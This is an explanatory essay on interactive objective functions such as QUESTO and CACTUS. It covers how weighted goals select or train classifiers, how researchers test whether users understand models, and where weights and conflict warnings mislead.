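# Interactive objective functions and how far they explain what a trained model does

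## Objectives, trained models and what it means to understand them

An interactive objective function is an on-screen display of the goals that a machine-learning model has to meet. A user can inspect each goal, change how much it counts, and have the computer produce a new model to match. *CACTUS* (Das and Endert, 2021) describes such a tool, which extends an earlier system called QUESTO and also flags goals that conflict. These tools come from visual analytics, a field that builds graphical interfaces for data analysis so that people can do more of it without writing code. Das and Endert also thought the display might help people interpret the models it produces. Whether it can depends on what "understanding a model" means, and people use that phrase for several quite different things.

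### A loan model and its objectives

A lender might want software to decide which loan applications to approve. Its records of past loans, which contain some facts about each borrower and whether the borrower repaid, form the training set. A learning algorithm uses these records to produce a model, a procedure that takes in a new application and outputs an answer, here "approve" or "refuse". A model that sorts cases into categories like this is called a classifier.

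Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, built something close to this for an experiment. They used a public data set of 614 loan requests to train a random forest to predict whether a borrower would miss a payment, based on seven facts about each applicant, such as the number of dependants. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, in this case 100, each of which reaches its prediction through a series of simple questions about the applicant. The forest was right 83% of the time on the fifth of the records that the researchers had held back for testing.

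That 83% comes from a very simple objective function. An objective function is a formula that gives a model a number for how well it meets stated goals, and here the only goal is to be right often. Most lenders would want more than that. Each further goal becomes an objective term with its own score, and a common way to combine the terms, which CACTUS also uses, is a weighted sum:

O = w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + wₖtₖ

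Each t is the score on one term, and each w is that term's weight, the number that multiplies the score before the addition.

Changing the weights can change which classifier the lender chooses without changing either classifier. Suppose, as an invented example, that the lender cares about accuracy over all applications and also about accuracy on a short list that a loan officer has marked as cases the model must get right. Classifier A scores 0.85 and 0.60 on these two terms, and classifier B scores 0.80 and 0.90. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, A has the higher weighted score, 0.825 to 0.81. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, B has the higher score, 0.84 to 0.75.

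An objective function that chooses among finished models is a selection objective. In CACTUS, a separate program produces a batch of candidate classifiers (Das and Endert give 200 as an example), the user's formula scores each one, and CACTUS displays the one with the highest score. A training objective directly adjusts the model's internal parameters while the model is still learning.

Many projects use both a training objective and a separate check to decide which version of a model to keep. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, trained neural networks for a study of explanations, including one that predicted from census-style records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Their training objective was cross-entropy loss, a penalty that grows as the network puts less probability on the correct answer. (A loss is an objective with the sign flipped, so training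 lowers it.) They also used early stopping, which means testing the network on separate validation data during training and stopping when those results no longer improve. They used the validation data only to choose which version of the network to keep, not to adjust its parameters.

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns from rewards rather than from a list of right answers. It takes an action in some situation and receives a number, the reward. The reward function sets these numbers, and training tries to raise their sum over time. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) built an agent for a small war game in which it had to attack one of four quadrants of a map at every turn. One early attack earned it 21 points for damaging an enemy object and 100 more for destroying it, while harming friendly objects lost it points.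 Over 30,000 practice games, the agent learned to estimate the total reward to expect from taking action a in situation s, written Q(s, a), with later rewards counting for somewhat less. After training, it took whichever action had the highest estimate. A rule like this, which picks an action for each situation, is called a policy, and in reinforcement learning the policy is the model whose behaviour people want explained. It relies on learned estimates of reward, which can be wrong even when the reward function is exactly what its author intended.

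### Four things a person can understand

*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) notes that explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems intelligible to people, has no uniform definition of understanding. The paper adopts a proposal by Speith, Crook and colleagues in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2024) to treat understanding as a set of human abilities. This is practical because researchers can test for abilities, and a person can have one but lack another. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) credits Páez with an older distinction between functional understanding ("What is its purpose?") and mechanistic understanding ("How does something work?").

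When the user sets the goals, it helps to divide things a little more finely. The user may understand:

- what they asked for, meaning the objective terms and their weights;
- how well the model scored on those terms;
- what the model will do on new cases;
- how the model computes its answer.

A loan officer who knows what the forest is for and that it scored 83% still can't tell what kind of mistakes it makes. It was scored on a fifth of the 614 requests, or about 123, so it got roughly 21 wrong. Those might be mostly sound borrowers it would have turned away or mostly bad risks it would have approved. The score is also less impressive than it looks, because about 32% of the borrowers in the data defaulted, so a rule that approved everybody would have been right around 68% of the time. The officer also couldn't follow how a hundred trees vote, though any single tree would be easy enough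 to follow.

The participants in the loan experiment had much more information than this imaginary officer. They had up to ten minutes with a table of applications in which coloured shading showed how much each fact raised or lowered the predicted risk, and they could load more applications or make up their own. They then answered eight questions about what the model would predict. The group that worked with a supervisor got 2.85 right on average and an online group got 2.66, where blind guessing would give 1.86. Both groups did better than chance, but neither could reliably predict what the model would do.

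It is also possible, though less obviously so, to predict a model without knowing how it computes. Five of the forest's inputs have two possible values, one has three and one has four, so only 384 different applicants are possible. Someone could predict the forest perfectly by looking up each applicant in a table of its 384 outputs, without knowing how the trees produced any of them. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) makes the general point that being able to replicate a process does not imply understanding it.

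People can also predict a model's decisions without being able to state its rule. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 participants to predict how a simulated AI would classify wavy curves. The AI's rule was whether a particular stretch of the curve held a peak or a valley. Of the 51 people shown fully accurate highlighting of that stretch, 23 predicted at least 16 of 20 test cases correctly. Only 12 of those 23 could name the rule, while nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern. As the researchers acknowledge, some of these 11 may have known the rule but failed to put it into words, so the gap between prediction and understanding could be smaller than the counts suggest.

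People can also see a model's whole computation and still predict its output less accurately than people who see less of it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) had people work with a model that priced New York apartments by multiplying each feature by a fixed number and adding up the results. One group saw all eight features and their multipliers, so the whole computation was on the screen. In an analysis the researchers added afterward, this group was worse at guessing the model's predictions than every other group, including those who saw no multipliers.

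### How researchers measure understanding

The most direct method is a behavioural prediction test, in which people predict what a model will do on cases they have not seen. In the simplest version, called forward simulation, a participant might, for example, look at a new loan application and predict the model's answer.

This experiment is easy to get wrong. The loan forest is right on 83% of applications, so a participant with perfect judgement about borrowers would match it that often while knowing nothing about it. Hase and Bansal therefore picked test cases so that the model was right on half of them, which leaves a person who guesses the true answer with 50%. They also had participants predict the same cases twice, before and after studying explanations of other examples, so that they could credit any gain to the explanations. Of the five explanation methods they tried, only LIME gave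 a clear improvement across their tests, and only on data in tables. LIME approximates the model near a single case with a simple weighted sum, and it raised participants' accuracy by about 11 percentage points.

Counterfactual simulation is a harder test. The participant sees an application and the model's answer to it, then predicts whether the answer will change for an altered copy, such as the same application without the black mark on the credit report. To do well, a person needs some sense of which facts affect the model's answer, which is closer to understanding the computation, though the 384-row table would also be enough to pass. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) both apply the test to language models to find out whether a model's explanations of its own answers help people predict what it will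 answer next.

Spotting a model's errors is a separate skill, and perhaps the one a lender cares about most. In the first apartment experiment, with 1,250 participants, the last two of twelve test apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. People who saw a simple model with its two multipliers best predicted its prices, but people who could see the multipliers corrected these two mistakes less often than people who saw only a black box. In a later experiment, when a note pointed out the unusual apartments, the two groups did about equally well. The most likely explanation is that the visible detail had distracted people from the apartments themselves.

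Lastly, researchers can ask participants to rate their agreement with a statement such as "I understand how the AI made this recommendation." This takes little effort, and many studies do it.

### Why ratings and scores are weaker evidence

People are poor judges of how well they understand a model. In the loan experiment, the online group rated its understanding at 4.33 on a seven-point scale before seeing any explanations and 4.75 after studying them. The supervised group rated its understanding at 4.60 after studying the explanations. When participants saw their own test results, the ratings fell to 3.64 in the online group and 3.73 in the supervised group. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they know how a complicated thing works until they have to use the knowledge.

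In the study of wavy curves, participants who saw the least accurate highlighting correctly predicted 52.5% of the AI's decisions on average, when random guessing would get 50%. Still, 37% of them agreed that they understood how the AI worked. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, reports that perceived and actual understanding often differ.

People's preferences are also an unreliable guide to which explanations help them. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), participants judged the fat content of meals from photographs, with advice from a simulated AI. Most preferred the version that listed ingredients as its explanation to the one that showed similar meals. But when the advice was wrong, they answered correctly 48% of the time with the ingredients and 63% of the time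 with the similar meals.

Task scores have a different weakness, since they can rise without anybody learning anything. In the same experiment, people with no AI got 46% of the questions right, while people who received recommendations without explanations, and so had an answer to copy, got 68%. Similarly, a user with weights on a screen can move a slider, produce a new model, keep the change if the score went up, and repeat. This procedure finds better models, and it works just as well for a user who has no idea why the score changed. If people end a session with a higher score, the display has probably helped them search, but the score doesn't show what they know about the resulting model.

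Prediction tests can miss differences between explanations. In the meal study, participants who only had to predict the AI were correct 64% of the time with either style of explanation, and the difference in catching errors appeared only when they made real decisions. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that a prediction test forces people to attend to explanations they would otherwise skip. Baer and colleagues treat prediction as a minimal requirement. That seems about right, since people can pass without knowing how the model computes its answer, but they have not understood much if they can't beat guessing on a fair test.

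Das and Endert themselves write that more research must confirm whether interactive objective functions can explain models. Suppose the loan officer spends an afternoon adjusting weights and resolving conflicts, and a colleague sees only the final model and its score. The question is whether the officer can now predict better than the colleague which applicants the model will refuse, and explain how it reaches those decisions, or whether the lender just has a higher-scoring model.

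## How a user's goals are turned into a score that picks a model

CACTUS builds on QUESTO, a classifier-making tool that came out a year earlier. Following a loan officer's marks through QUESTO, from rows in a table to a finished random forest, shows where the officer's goals do and don't affect the model.

### Steering tools before QUESTO

People could adjust a classifier on screen well before they could see its objective function there. *Interactive Optimization for Steering Machine Classification* (Kapoor, Lee and colleagues, 2010) describes ManiMatrix, a tool built around the confusion matrix, a grid that counts how many cases of each true class the classifier put into each predicted class. If the grid shows six sound borrowers classified as "refuse", the user can click an arrow to ask for five. ManiMatrix then searches for a set of penalties on the different mistakes that would produce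 the new count, and notifies the user if it finds none.

These penalties act after the classifier has done its work. The classifier gives each case a probability pᵢ of belonging to class i, and ManiMatrix picks the label j with the lowest expected penalty:

Riskⱼ = Σᵢ pᵢ · Costᵢⱼ

Costᵢⱼ is the penalty for labelling a case j when it is really i. Suppose a forest gives an applicant a 30% chance of default. If both kinds of mistake have a penalty of 1, the expected penalty is 0.3 for approving and 0.7 for refusing, so the applicant is approved. If the penalty for lending to a defaulter rises to 4, the expected penalty for approving becomes 1.2, and the applicant is refused. The forest's estimate is still 30%, but the cutoff for refusal has moved from 50% to 20%. The loan officer can state exactly how the estimate led to the decision, but knows no more than before about how the forest produced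 the estimate.

Later tools let users influence earlier steps in building the model. *Empowering Users to Communicate Their Preferences to Machine Learning Models* (Das, 2021) describes BEAMES, which let a user "like" one of several models that predict house prices and then tried more models with similar settings. *Gaggle* (Das, Cashman and colleagues, 2020) let users drag items into classes and then searched for a model to match. In most such tools, the developers had fixed the objective function in advance and users often could not see or change it, whereas QUESTO displayed it on the screen.

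### From marked rows to term scores

To decide which goals to offer in *QUESTO*, Das, Xu and colleagues (2020) reviewed 61 papers, including 18 visual analytics systems, and identified 15 kinds of goal, which they call constraints, in four categories. Four concern individual rows of the table and three concern its columns. They also name four standard measures of accuracy, which make up the other eight if each is counted once for the training data and once for the test data.

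| Category | Term | What the user specifies | What QUESTO does with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance-based | Critical | Rows the model must get right | Scores the share of these rows whose prediction matches the recorded label |
| Instance-based | Similarity | Rows that belong together, or pairs that belong apart | Scores the share of "similar" rows that get the group's most common recorded label, adds the share of "different" pairs that get different labels, and rescales |
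| Instance-based | Candidate | Good examples of a class | Makes these rows count more in training, then scores the share that the model puts in that class |
| Instance-based | Ignore | Noisy or odd rows | Deletes them from the training data |
| Feature-based | Feature selection, correlation, variance | Columns to keep, columns that overlap, columns that barely vary | Chooses which columns the model receives |
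| Train-objectives | Accuracy, precision, recall, F1 | Which measures matter | Computes them on the training rows |
| Test-objectives | Accuracy, precision, recall, F1 | Which measures matter | Computes them on rows kept out of training |

All the scores range from 0 to 1. For a model that flags likely defaulters, precision is the share of flagged applicants who defaulted, and recall is the share of defaulters that the model flagged. F1 combines the two into a number that is high only when both are high.

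Das and colleagues illustrate the Critical term with a company deciding which clients should get a loan. An analyst there knows that a few clients are especially profitable and wants a model that gets those right. If the analyst marks ten and a forest gets nine right, the forest's Critical score is 0.9. But QUESTO makes these predictions on the training rows, and a forest of deep trees will usually reproduce the labels it learned from. A perfect Critical score is therefore fairly weak evidence that the forest will do well on new profitable clients.

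Under QUESTO's Similarity rule, the user marks rows as similar without naming a class, and QUESTO looks up the most common recorded label among them. Suppose the officer marks five applications as similar, and three of those borrowers repaid while two defaulted. A forest that predicts default for all five scores 0, even though it keeps them together as the officer asked. A forest that splits them exactly as the records do scores 0.6. The rule therefore doesn't quite measure what its name suggests, and an officer who takes the word "Similar" on the screen literally has misunderstood the objective before even considering the model.

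The score may also include terms the officer didn't ask for. QUESTO infers Critical and Candidate rows from how people filter and explore the table, although users can override its inferences.

### From term scores to a chosen forest

QUESTO combines the term scores into a single score, O, using the same kind of weighted sum as CACTUS. The weights sum to 1 and start out equal. The user changes them with sliders, one under each of the four categories.

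QUESTO uses Hyperopt, an existing search tool, to build 100 random forests with different hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training starts. The settings that vary are the maximum depth of each tree, the minimum number of rows needed for a split, and the formula used to choose each split. Each forest predicts labels for the training and test rows. QUESTO computes the term scores from these predictions and uses O to rank the forests.

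Suppose the officer uses only two terms, Critical and test accuracy, and the pool contains these three forests. The numbers are invented.

| Forest | Critical | Test accuracy | O with equal weights | O with 0.8 on Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.884 |

Equal weights select C, the forest, while a weight of 0.8 on Critical selects A. The switch happens at a weight of about 0.55, so moving the slider slightly from its starting position replaces the forest with A, and moving it further, even to 1, doesn't change the selection again.

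Choosing the best of 100 forests on a set of test rows favours forests that were lucky on those rows, and the problem gets worse if the user repeats the process on the same rows. QUESTO therefore uses a fresh test subset in each round and holds back a further validation set until the user is finished. Changing the test subset makes scores harder to compare between rounds. The loan experiment held back 123 test rows. On that many rows, the measured accuracy of a forest like C would vary by about 3.5 percentage points either way by chance. With equal weights, that would move O by nearly 0.02, which is more than C's lead of 0.01 over A.

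### What the score explains

An officer can get a complete explanation of why QUESTO chose C. Forest C is 0.10 worse than A on Critical but 0.12 better on accuracy, which gives it a lead of 0.01 with equal weights. This explanation holds only for this pool, because QUESTO would have picked A under the same goals and weights if the search had happened not to produce C.

An applicant whom C refuses may want to know which of their details led to the refusal. O can't explain this, because the trees were grown under a different objective, one that doesn't use the officer's Critical marks or slider positions. To choose a question, a tree-growing algorithm compares how well the possible questions separate the labels. One common measure, Gini impurity, is 1 minus the sum of the squared class shares. Ten applicants of whom six repaid have an impurity of 1 − 0.6² − 0.4² = 0.48. If a question splits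 them into five who all repaid and five of whom only one did, the two groups have impurities of 0 and 0.32, an average of 0.16. The algorithm keeps the question that lowers the impurity most, then does the same within each group.

Das and colleagues contrast their method with designing the loss function for a random forest, and write that "our technique treats each model as a black box." They also report that, in their user study, the workflow did not help people understand the modelling process.

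The score can also influence which forests get built. Hyperopt can try settings at random, or it can use the scores of earlier attempts to decide what to try next (Bergstra, Yamins and Cox, 2013). With the second method, a user who cares about test accuracy may end up with a pool full of shallow trees if shallow trees did well early on. Even then, the user's goals affect the forests only through the hyperparameters, because Hyperopt gets only a number back from each attempt.

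QUESTO's screen shows more than O. It also marks each prediction as right or wrong, displays confusion matrices and lists the selected forest's three most important features. An officer could learn something about how the forest behaves from these displays. But they would be just as informative if somebody else had picked the forest, so it is hard to credit the interactive objective function with anything the officer learns from them.

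### Goals that change the training

Three kinds of input alter the forest itself. Marking rows as Candidate gives them more weight in choosing the trees' splits. Ignore deletes rows from the training data, and feature selection removes columns.

Of the three, removing a column gives the officer the most certain knowledge. A forest trained without the number of dependants can't base a decision on it. But the forest may still get some of the same information from a related column, such as marital status, so the officer has to find out separately what it uses instead.

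The Candidate mark is less definite. The extra emphasis makes the forest more likely to put those rows in the intended class, but the officer can't tell from the screen which questions changed or which other applicants now get a different answer. QUESTO also computes a term score from the same rows, so a single mark affects both how it trains the forests and how it grades them.

When a user marks rows as Ignore, part of the improvement may not come from better predictions, because QUESTO leaves those rows out when it computes measures on the training data. Suppose a forest gets 400 of 491 training rows right, or 81%. If the officer marks 20 of its mistakes as Ignore and every other prediction stays the same, accuracy rises to 400 out of 471, or 85%.

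### When the weighted sum is the training loss

In other systems the weighted sum directly adjusts the model's parameters. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Debias Once*, trained neural networks on a loss with two terms:

L = L_ce + αL_f

L_ce is the usual cross-entropy loss, and L_f is the difference between the network's average scores for two groups, such as men and women. The user chooses α, from 0 to 1, to set how much that difference matters.

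Normally each value of α would need its own training run. Han and colleagues instead gave one network two complete sets of parameters, ω₁ and ω₂. For each batch of training data, their program draws a random α, blends the two sets as (1 − α)ω₁ + αω₂, computes the blended network's loss for that α, and adjusts both sets to reduce it. After training, the user picks an α and immediately gets the corresponding blend. Training took 36% longer on average than for a single ordinary network, and the blends did about as well as networks trained separately for each trade-off.

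Here the objective helped determine the network's parameters. The officer's Critical marks only affected whether Forest C was chosen, so it would make the same predictions even if the officer had never made them. A network trained with a high α has a small gap between the groups because training reduced the gap. This supports a stronger explanation than QUESTO's formula can, but still an incomplete one. If the average scores were 0.6 and 0.4, training could have closed the gap by raising one group's scores, lowering the other's, or changing both. The value of α doesn't show which of these happened, or which facts about an applicant the network now relies on.

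Training on the user's goals also restricts what the goals can be. Neural networks learn by making small changes to their parameters in whichever direction lowers the loss. A count of correct Critical rows can't guide these changes, since a tiny change to a parameter usually leaves the count the same. In L_f, Han and colleagues use average scores rather than counts of yes and no answers, and these averages do shift slightly with every parameter. A selection objective has no such restriction. QUESTO can score a forest on anything it can count because it doesn't need to use the forest's internals.

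The weights can also change during training. In *DLC* (2026), a paper on image restoration, a controller adjusts the weights on several loss terms at intervals, in response to separate measures of quality. A display of the final weights would then cover only the last stretch of training, so a user would need the whole history to know what the model had been trained to do.

Geissler, Krupp and colleagues (2025), in *Human in the Latent Loop (HILL)*, put a person's judgement into the loss more directly. Their tool pauses training and shows a map of how the network groups its data internally. The user drags points or whole clusters to where they think they belong, and the tool adds a penalty based on that arrangement to the cross-entropy loss, with an adjustable α that the researchers set to 0.5. They tested it with 14 people on two data sets, and the best runs beat ordinary training by 1.6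 and 2.2 percentage points. One participant said, "It's not so much a black box anymore", but some struggled to tell whether their changes helped. The researchers collected ratings and interviews but did not test whether anyone could predict the network's answers, so the study can't show which impression was more accurate.

### Newer ways to state the goals

Choosing among finished models by a weighted score is still common. In *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), users re-rank the language models on a public leaderboard by choosing categories of prompts and setting a weight for each. They can also open the prompts behind a score and look at cases where a model did unusually well or badly, which probably teaches them more about the model than its rank does.

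*MLIPilot* (2026) adds hard limits. An AI agent designs models that predict the energies of groups of atoms, and the user states goals in ordinary language, such as an energy error below 10 units per atom. The program turns this into a target of 10 and an outer limit of 40. It keeps a new model only if the overall score improves and every measure stays within its limit, and it checks that the scoring code hasn't changed since the start. The limits prevent a good score on one measure from making up for a terrible score on another. If the loan officer could require a test accuracy of at least 0.80, forest A would be ruled out at any weight.

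With other systems, the user doesn't have to set weights. *Interactive Hyperparameter Optimization in Multi-Objective Problems via Preference Learning* (2023) shows people pairs of Pareto fronts, each a set of results in which no objective can improve without another getting worse, and learns from their choices how to score new fronts. This is easier for the user, but the learned scoring rule may be harder to interpret than a row of sliders, which would make even the reason for choosing a model less clear.

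*ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) uses a language model to translate requests in ordinary language into weights or other numerical settings for an optimizer. After each solution, the system explains how it translated the request. Ceyhan applied it to assigning couriers to food orders, rather than to choosing classifiers, and found that the translation was sometimes wrong. Ceyhan proposes showing users the numbers and letting them make corrections, which would serve some of the same purpose as QUESTO's sliders. In the simulated comparisons with older methods, another language model played the user, so the results measure how well the translation guides a search but not whether people understand the resulting weights.

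## What weights and conflict warnings tell the user

A goal in an objective function affects the choice of model only to the extent that the candidate models differ on it, so a user can't judge how much a goal matters from its weight alone. A goal with a weight of 0.9 usually doesn't matter nine times as much as a goal with a weight of 0.1.

### A weight is an exchange rate

Even with the sliders set to favour accuracy, the loan officer could easily end up with the least accurate forest in the pool. Suppose test accuracy has a weight of 0.9 and Critical, the share of specially marked rows that a forest gets right, has a weight of 0.1. Every forest in the pool scores between 0.90 and 0.92 on accuracy, but the Critical scores range from 0.20 to 0.90. Going from the worst score to the best adds 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 to a forest's total for accuracy and 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.07 for Critical, almost four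 times as much. A forest with 0.90 on both terms gets a total of 0.90, while one with 0.92 on accuracy and 0.20 on Critical gets 0.848.

The weights determine how much gain on one measure offsets a loss on another. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, a gain of 0.01 in accuracy makes up for a loss of 0.09 on Critical, whatever forests the pool contains. So the officer could check the setting by asking whether one more correct answer per hundred applicants justifies nine more mistakes per hundred marked clients.

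Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, make the same point about composite indicators, the weighted averages behind university league tables and country rankings. Publishers and readers treat the weights as measures of importance, but the ratio of two weights shows only how much of one variable offsets a loss of the other. Paruolo and colleagues measure a variable's importance by estimating how much the variance of the total score would fall, on average, if that variable were fixed. In a 2008 league table from the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, the teacher-student ratio had a weight of 0.20 and a survey of recruiters had a weight of 0.10, but fixing the recruiter survey would have reduced the variance of the total scores by about 54%, compared with about 20% for the teacher-student ratio.

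When terms are correlated, their weights can also misrepresent their importance. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a dean who scores staff on publications, teaching and administrative work, with equal weights and equal spread. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 and publications are unrelated to either, the squared correlation with the total score is 0.66 for teaching and 0.23 for publications. A researcher could fairly complain that teaching counts almost three times as much. Users of QUESTO can easily make a similar mistake because it offers accuracy, precision, recall and F1 as separate terms, and these often rise and fall together. An officer who ticks all four, adds Critical and leaves the weights equal has probably put four-fifths of the weight on something close to a single goal.

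Showing each term's range across the candidates beside its slider seems better than rescaling the scores. Rescaling would give the worst forest in the pool 0 on each term and the best 1. In the example above, accuracy would then dominate, as the officer intended, but the trade-off would be unreasonable, because a gain of about 0.002 in accuracy would outweigh a fall from 0.90 to 0.20 on Critical. The trade-off would also change whenever a new pool had a different best or worst forest.

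Even a well-informed user can't always give each variable the importance they want by adjusting the weights. Paruolo and colleagues studied six indicators and found that, for most of them, no set of non-negative weights could produce the stated importance because of the correlations among the variables.

### Compromises that no weights select

Suppose a pool contains three forests that score (1, 0), (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 1) on two terms. Swapping any one for another improves one term and worsens the other, so all three are on the Pareto front. A fourth forest scoring (0.3, 0.3) would be off the front, because (0.4, 0.4) is better on both terms.

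If the weight on term 1 is w and the weight on term 2 is 1 − w, the three forests get totals of w, 0.4 and 1 − w. The larger of w and 1 − w is at least 0.5, so the balanced forest loses at every setting of the slider. If it had scored 0.6 on both terms, it would have won for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

The difference is whether the balanced forest lies inside or outside the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), which passes through (0.5, 0.5). Das and Dennis (1997) give the general geometric argument in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*. (This is Indraneel Das, not the Subhajit Das who built QUESTO.) Weighted sums can reach every part of the Pareto front only when the front is convex, which for scores like these means bulging outward. Where the front dips inward, as it does here, no slider setting reaches that part.

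As the officer moves the slider from one end to the other, the result switches suddenly from one extreme forest to the other. The officer might reasonably conclude that every available forest must sacrifice one of the goals completely, although the search has already built one that doesn't. QUESTO lets users browse the scores of several forests, so an officer might still find the balanced one, but CACTUS displays only the forest with the highest total.

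Other selection rules can pick the balanced forest. One is to choose the forest whose worst score is highest. The balanced forest's worst score is 0.4, and the other two forests' worst scores are both 0. Another is to add hard limits like those in MLIPilot. With a minimum of 0.3 on each term, only the balanced forest passes.

### When training barely responds to a weight

Weights can be even harder to interpret when they are part of the training objective. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on competition mathematics with two rewards. An answer earned 1 for being correct and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, expecting longer answers.

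At weights of 0.75 and 0.5, the share of answers over the length limit moved by only 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points on problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition, under the standard training method, GRPO. It clearly rose only at 0.25. Liu and colleagues think this is because writing a short answer is much easier to learn than getting the answer right, so the model learns brevity first at almost any weight.

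The way GRPO scales rewards may contribute. GRPO has the model write a group of answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the spread of rewards in the group. The results determine which answers training makes more likely. Suppose a group contains two correct answers, one short and one too long, and the weight on length is w. Their rewards are 1 + w and 1. The spread is proportional to w, so dividing by it cancels the weight, and the results are about 0.71 and −0.71 whatever w is. The same happens in any group where the answers differ only in length.

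This can't be the whole explanation. The researchers' own method, GDPO, rescales each reward separately and applies the weights afterwards, so the weights don't cancel within the group. Yet the share of overlong answers moved by only 1.3 and 0.6 points at the same two settings. GDPO does address a version of the dean's problem. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning music notation into programs, explains that rewards that vary a lot can dominate the total if they are rescaled only after being added together.

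The weights finally worked when Liu and colleagues changed the objective to give the length reward only for correct answers, so the model could no longer earn it with short, wrong ones. Lowering the reward's weight from 1 to 0.25 then steadily raised the share of overlong answers under both training methods. A user could therefore have learned something useful about the new objective from a length slider, but very little about the old one, although the two sliders would have looked identical.

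### How CACTUS finds and displays conflicts

The longer paper on CACTUS describes two aims, helping users "perceive and interpret" the terms of an objective function and helping them find and resolve conflicts among those terms. Das and Endert's abstract for a 2021 visualization conference mentions only the conflicts.

Das and Endert distinguish logical conflicts, in which the user's goals contradict each other, from breaches of good machine-learning practice. They also separate logical conflicts that a program can find before training from those that appear only after it has built some models. CACTUS handles only logical conflicts that exist before training.

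| Example | Category | Does CACTUS report it? |
|---|---|---|
| The same row is marked both Critical and Ignore | Logical, before training | Yes |
| A heavy weight on training accuracy keeps the search from finding a model that satisfies Similarity | Logical, after training | No |
| The user asks for good results on the training rows but sets no goal for unseen rows | Breach of good practice | No |
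| The user asks only for accuracy when one class is rare | Breach of good practice | No |

CACTUS stores the marks under each term as a list of row IDs. To find conflicts, it compares every pair of lists and reports any ID that appears on both. If the officer marks application 212 as Critical and later as Ignore, CACTUS reports a conflict containing application 212. This check doesn't need a model, so the warning can appear before the officer trains one.

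The main display is a table with a column for each term and a row for each conflicting pair. Small charts in each row compare the shared data with everything else under the two terms, using the columns of data that vary most. Clicking on a conflict opens scatterplots of the rows and a Venn diagram of the two lists. The user can then move the shared rows to one term, remove them, or export them to a notebook (a document for writing and running code) and rewrite the terms there. Above the table, bars show how well each successive model scored on each term, and a gallery keeps earlier versions of the objective function so the user can return to them.

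CACTUS also shows a recommended weight as a grey bar beside each slider. These recommendations are random at first. After several rounds, CACTUS bases them on which weights went with high overall accuracy and a high score on that slider's term. They are best read as suggestions for which weights to try next. If the officer cares more about a few profitable clients than about overall accuracy, CACTUS can't tell how much more from which weights produced accurate models. A user who copies the recommendations lets past accuracy partly determine how the terms are traded off, or chance in the first rounds.

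### False alarms and misses

A shared row is one that the user put on two lists. Whether that is a problem depends on what the two terms require. Das and Endert count a row marked both Similarity and Candidate as a logical conflict, but QUESTO's scoring rules often allow a model to satisfy both.

Suppose the officer marks five applications as Similar and also as Candidates for the class "repaid", and all five borrowers repaid. A forest that predicts repayment for all five gets the maximum score on both terms, but CACTUS would still report five conflicting rows. If the officer responded by removing the rows from Candidate, they would lose the extra emphasis that Candidate gives them in training, and the forest would change even though the two terms were compatible.

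Now suppose three of the five borrowers repaid and two defaulted, and the officer marks all five as Candidates for "default". Similarity then rewards predictions of repayment, while Candidate rewards predictions of default. If a forest predicts default for two of the five, it scores 0.4 on Candidate and 0.6 on the Similar rows. The two scores add up to 1 however the forest divides the borrowers, so the conflict is unavoidable, but the Venn diagram shows the same overlap of five rows as before. CACTUS could distinguish the cases by comparing the label each term requires for each shared row.

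When Critical and Ignore overlap, the officer has marked the same application as both important and noise. That contradiction deserves a warning, but it doesn't show anything about the forest. A forest could still predict the application correctly after QUESTO deleted it from the training data, just as forests correctly predict test rows they were not trained on.

Comparing IDs can also miss conflicting demands that no model could satisfy together. In Chromik and colleagues' loan data, at least 230 of the 614 requests must repeat the facts of another request, because the seven recorded facts allow only 384 combinations. Suppose two borrowers have identical facts, but one repaid and the other defaulted. The officer marks the one who repaid as Critical and the one who defaulted as a Candidate for "default". The two rows have different IDs, so CACTUS finds no overlap. But a forest that uses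 only those seven facts must give both borrowers the same prediction, so it cannot satisfy both marks.

This conflict comes from the data and the columns the forest receives. The officer could create it accidentally by removing the only column that distinguishes two applicants. If the applicants are nearly identical, for example with incomes ten dollars apart, a deep enough tree can separate them by splitting between the two incomes. That satisfies both marks but probably makes the forest worse on new applicants. A program could find exact duplicates before training by comparing the rows' contents as well as their IDs. Near-duplicates are harder to find because someone has to decide how similar two rows must be to count.

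Das and Endert's worked example shows how easily a user can clear a warning without resolving the conflict. James, an imaginary analyst, is predicting cancer death rates in US counties, and CACTUS warns him that some counties are on both the Critical and Ignore lists. He replaces these counties in Critical with the most similar ones in the training data. The warning disappears because the IDs no longer match, but the objective function now treats some counties as noise and very similar counties as essential. Validation accuracy rises from 80.1% to 94.58%, but James has also rewritten the Similarity and Candidate terms, so the example doesn't show how much of the gain came from replacing the counties.

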